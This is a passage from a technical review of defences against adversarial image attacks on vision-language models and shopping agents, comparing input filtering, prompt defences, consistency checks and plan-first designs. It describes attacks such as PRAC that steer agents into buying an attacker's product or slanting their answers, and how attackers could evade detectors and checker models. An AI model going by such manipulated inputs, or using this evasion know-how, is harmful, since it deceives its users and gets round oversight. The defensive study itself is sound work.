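The share of the shift removed, as calculated for Lan and colleagues' results, is flawed because it compares treated altered pictures with untreated clean ones. A fairer comparison would need LLaVA's answers about clean pictures under each defence, which they don't report. The same calculation for Zhang and colleagues' negative attack gives the absurd result that JPEG compression removed 135% of the shift. Compression may have made the answers less negative in general, or the excess over 100% may be partly chance.

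A fair test therefore needs four rates: clean and altered pictures, each with and without the defence. If $C_d$ is the rate for clean pictures after treatment, the share of the attack's effect that remains is

$$\frac{A_d - C_d}{A_0 - C_0}$$

Suppose that LLaVA picked the critical answer only 10% of the time (an invented figure) when heavy noise was added to the clean city photograph. The attack's rate of 20.4% under the same noise would then mean that 19% of its effect remained, rather than the 3% given by the simpler calculation.

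The 20.4% rate also comes from a small sample, 11 answers out of 54, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 12% to 33%. If the true rate were at the upper end and the other rates were unchanged, the noise would have removed only about three quarters of the shift.

The way a defence is tested should depend on the harm the attack could do. For a chatbot, graders should score written answers separately for slant and relevance, because a defence that makes the model vague could reduce both slant and usefulness. For a shopping agent, the test should record how often it picks the attacker's product and how often it misreads a price or fails to finish the task. Protection and accuracy should be measured with the defence at the same settings, because protection under strong noise and accuracy under weak noise are results for two different versions of the defence.

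Tests of a defence have to include attackers who know about it and have had time to work around it. Results on old attack images show only how well it stops attackers who haven't noticed it. This matters most for public models, because an attacker can install the same defence on a private copy and publish only the images that get through. Secret settings give a hosted service some protection, but people who run an open model at home have to choose and install their own defence, and many of them won't do so.

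## Defences in prompts, output checks and system design

A developer can also leave the image unchanged and check the model's answer for signs of manipulation, or design the assistant so that a single image has less influence on the outcome.

### Why content filters have little to catch

Many companies filter a model's output for hateful, dangerous or illegal content. A harsh review of a city or an order for an ordinary shirt contains none of these. Lan and colleagues therefore argue that such filters may miss Phi's answers, and Seip and Hein argue the same about PRAC's purchases, but neither group tested a filter. The argument is plausible, though it doesn't hold for every published answer, since even a simple profanity filter would probably catch the city description that contains a swear word.

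A filter that looked for negativity instead of harm would also block honest criticism, such as an accurate review of a bad pizza. A single purchase is even weaker evidence of an attack. In the webshop, agents chose a product about four times as often when its photo was altered. If, hypothetically, one photo in 1,000 is altered, the chance that a chosen product has an altered photo is still only about 1 in 250. A shop could look for sudden jumps in what agents buy, but discounts can also cause them.

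### Two prompt defences tested on PRAC

An instruction hierarchy tells a model whose instructions take precedence, so that text on a web page can't override the user. Seip and Hein added such rules to the agent's system prompt and, in a separate test, asked the agent to reflect on its choice. The table gives selection success rates in per cent, all with the general prompt.

| Model | Clean photo | PRAC, no defence | PRAC, instruction hierarchy | PRAC, reflection |
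|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5 | 93.3 | 91.9 | 66.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9 | 82.5 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2 | 97.7 | 97.5 | 93.5 |
| EvoCUA | 21.6 | 75.4 | 67.9 | 62.3 |

The instruction hierarchy lowers the rate by at most 7.5 points, and that drop may come from changing the prompt rather than from the defence itself. Seip and Hein optimised the photos with the general prompt, so any change of prompt can weaken the attack a little. Switching EvoCUA to the other system prompts, without any defence, lowered its rate by 5 to 11 points.

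An instruction hierarchy helps when instructions conflict, for example when the user asks for a T-shirt and the page tells the agent to buy a gift card. PRAC's photo contains no instruction, and the agent buys a T-shirt as the user asked, so the hierarchy has nothing to overrule. The same applies to Phi, which Lan and colleagues trained on example answers.

Reflection removed about 36% of the attack's effect on Qwen and almost none on GLM. The altered photo is still in the context while the model reconsiders, so it can influence the second decision. It is unclear why the models differ so much. GLM and EvoCUA both reason explicitly before they act, but of the two, reflection helped only EvoCUA. Seip and Hein didn't optimise any photos against the reflection prompt, which an attacker could do.

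### Asking again with a changed image

Consistency checks repeat a question under different conditions and compare the answers. Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, describe one for image captions. It makes ten copies of a picture by cropping, masking, blurring and compressing it, and lets the picture through if the encoder's features stay similar enough:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{sim}\big(z(x),\, z(T_k(x))\big) \ge \tau$$

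Here $z$ is the encoder, $T_k(x)$ is one of the $K$ copies of picture $x$, and the threshold $\tau$ lets about 95% of clean pictures through. If a picture fails this check, the model captions the original and every copy, and a program measures how much the captions differ in meaning. If they differ too much, a larger language model without access to the picture writes a new caption from the details that most of the captions share.

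Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD on 1,000 photographs with three attacks that make models describe the wrong thing. It detected 91% to nearly 100% of the altered pictures and let through 93% to 96% of the clean ones. One attack reduced the similarity between LLaVA's captions and the reference captions from 0.722 to 0.268, and VALD restored it to 0.716. A picture that passes the first check takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 without the defence, and one that goes through every stage takes 22.9 seconds. If 5% of clean pictures go through every stage, the average is about 3 seconds.

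VALD's protection depends on the variety of its copies. A version that used only crops gave no protection against M-Attack, which uses random crops to make its images. VALD can also fail when most copies lead to the same mistake. For one noisy picture of two motorcycles, most of the captions mentioned a third motorcycle, and so did the final caption.

VALD has not been tested on preference shifts and may work less well on them. Captions about a dog and a fire hydrant differ in their main object, but captions that describe the same street as lively or overcrowded may not differ enough for VALD to detect the attack. Its last stage also relies on most captions agreeing about the facts, and whether a street is lively or overcrowded is a matter of opinion.

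An agent's choices are easier to compare. A check could run Qwen on each page with and without light JPEG compression, which removes most of PRAC's effect on Qwen, and flag the page if the choices differ. If the two choices were independent, they would differ on about 74% of attacked pages. The number of false alarms depends on how consistently Qwen chooses on clean pages, which Seip and Hein don't report. An agent that picks at random among five shirts would cause a false alarm on 80% of clean pages.

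Detectors can also lose much of their accuracy when attackers know about them. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that measures how well an image matches a fixed set of text prompts and how much the matches change after a slight shift, blur or change of contrast. A small network turns 43 such measurements into a score. With three attacks designed without regard to the detector, an altered image scored higher than a clean one about 99% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the attacks were designed to evade the detector as well, this fell to 79% on one dataset and 84% on another. The detector takes about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for a simple check of the model's confidence. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested it on image classification, not on preferences.

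### Removing the image or asking a second model

If a question has nothing to do with the image, the assistant can answer it again without the image and compare the answers. If it recommends GameStop only when an earlier landmark photo is in the context, for example, the photo is the likely cause. This check requires several extra answers per question, because the assistant's answers vary even with the same input and it would have to repeat both versions a few times.

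The check doesn't work for questions about the photo itself. The assistant could replace the photo with a text description, but if the same model writes the description, it may be slanted too. In one of Lan and colleagues' examples, the user asked only what kind of environment the picture showed, and LLaVA called it chaotic and miserable. Both checks are untested on preference shifts.

Another method, MELON (2025), hides the user's request and runs the agent again. If the agent still sends an email that nobody asked for, the instruction probably came from something it read. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) point out that this method is hard to apply to computer-use agents, because clicks and keystrokes reveal little about the task. MELON would probably miss PRAC anyway, since the altered photo gives the agent no reason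 to shop without a request.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tested a defence in which one model found items on the screen and a second judged whether the first model's answer fit the screenshot and the instruction. They then altered the pixels of an advertising banner so that the first model gave a plausible explanation and plausible coordinates. The attack got past the checker, even at settings strict enough to cause many false alarms. The researchers also compared the screenshot with the page's code, which exposed fake cookie notices in simple banners but not in banners whose code also imitated a cookie notice.

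The second model greatly increases token use. Foerster and colleagues' basic design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and adding the checker raised this to 6.57 times.

They didn't test product preferences, but their results suggest that a second model should choose a shirt without seeing the first model's answer. If a developer instead asks it whether the chosen shirt is reasonable, it will probably approve, because the shirt is reasonable. PRAC's photos barely affected two small closed models, so one of these could serve as the second model. But two unaffected models may also disagree about equally good shirts, and Seip and Hein made photos that worked on three open models at once.

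### Limiting what a photo can decide

Foerster and colleagues have one model write the agent's whole plan, including alternative branches, before it sees any web page. A separate model reads the screen but can't change the plan, so a page can't add a step. A false reading can still make the agent take the wrong branch. To prevent this, Zingrillo and colleagues built COBRA, which limits the sites, operations and values that each branch may use. If the request lacks a critical value, the user has to supply it before the agent starts.

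COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in its developers' benchmark. Of the 74 attacks that they could also run on other agents, 94.4% succeeded against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against the earlier plan-first design. But the developers counted an attack as successful only if the agent broke one of the limits. Buying one permitted shirt instead of another breaks no limit, so the result doesn't cover PRAC. Planning blind also lowers the completion rate. With Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 computer tasks within five attempts, while the same model working step by step completed 51.0%.

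A defence against preference hijacking therefore has to reduce the photo's influence on the choice itself. Several simple measures could do this, though they are untested against these attacks.

A program can rank products by structured attributes such as price and rating without using any pixels. Just showing these attributes to the model isn't enough, because PRAC still worked on the booking site, which showed both price and rating. However, a program can't judge style, and sellers can still post fake reviews or misleading data.

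A chat assistant can remove an image from the context once it has answered the questions about it. This should stop a Visual Memory Injection photo from acting directly on a later request for stock advice. But if the user returns to the photo, the assistant has to load it again, which brings back the attack. Any slanted answers it has already given also stay in the conversation. Deleting old screenshots wouldn't stop PRAC, because the altered photo is in the current screenshot.

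The assistant can also show the user several products with the same kinds of facts about each. This uses some of the time the user hoped to save, and an attacker can still try to get a product onto the list. Asking for confirmation before payment takes less time and can catch a wrong size or total. But if a hijacked assistant has picked a suitable shirt at a fair price, the user has no reason to object and never learns which shirt it would have chosen without the attack.

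### A shopping assistant that reads the text first

Suppose a user wants a plain black T-shirt in size M for at most $25. Before opening the shop, the assistant asks for a minimum rating, and the user says 4.3. A program then reads the names, prices, sizes and ratings from the shop's product data, removes unsuitable shirts and keeps the three cheapest. A model sees the photos only after this step. It looks at each one in a separate conversation and answers only whether it shows a plain black T-shirt. The program replaces any shirt that fails with the next cheapest. The user sees the final three in order of price, including delivery, and chooses one.

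This hypothetical design removes much of what PRAC exploits. An altered photo can't draw attention away from rival photos that aren't on the same screen, and passing the check doesn't improve a shirt's rank. If the attacker's shirt is the fourth cheapest, the model sees its photo only when one of the three cheaper shirts fails the check, and the attacker can then gain only the last place on the list. If the model wrongly rejects 5% of suitable photos (an invented figure), it reaches the attacker's photo in about 14% of searches.

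The photo check is still vulnerable to attacks that change what a model sees in an image. The seller of a shirt with a large logo could alter the photo so that the model describes the shirt as plain. Such attacks can also work on closed models. However, the user would still see the logo when choosing a shirt.

The text data may become the easier target. If the program requires a rating of at least 4.3, a few fake reviews that raise a shirt from 4.2 to 4.3 are enough to get it considered. If a model, rather than a program, compares the descriptions, the seller can write text to influence it, which Jin and colleagues found very effective. And if the shop offers no product data and the assistant has to read prices from a screenshot, the model again sees all the photos together.

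The checkout is another weak point, because COBRA can enforce the $25 limit only if the browser's request to the shop includes the price. Zingrillo and colleagues note that a request may contain only item numbers. The assistant would then have to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement or a customer review could display a false total.

The design also works only for requests that the assistant can answer from text data. If the user asks for something elegant to wear to a wedding, price and size are little help in choosing an item. The assistant would have to compare photos, which lets the attacker's image directly influence the choice again.
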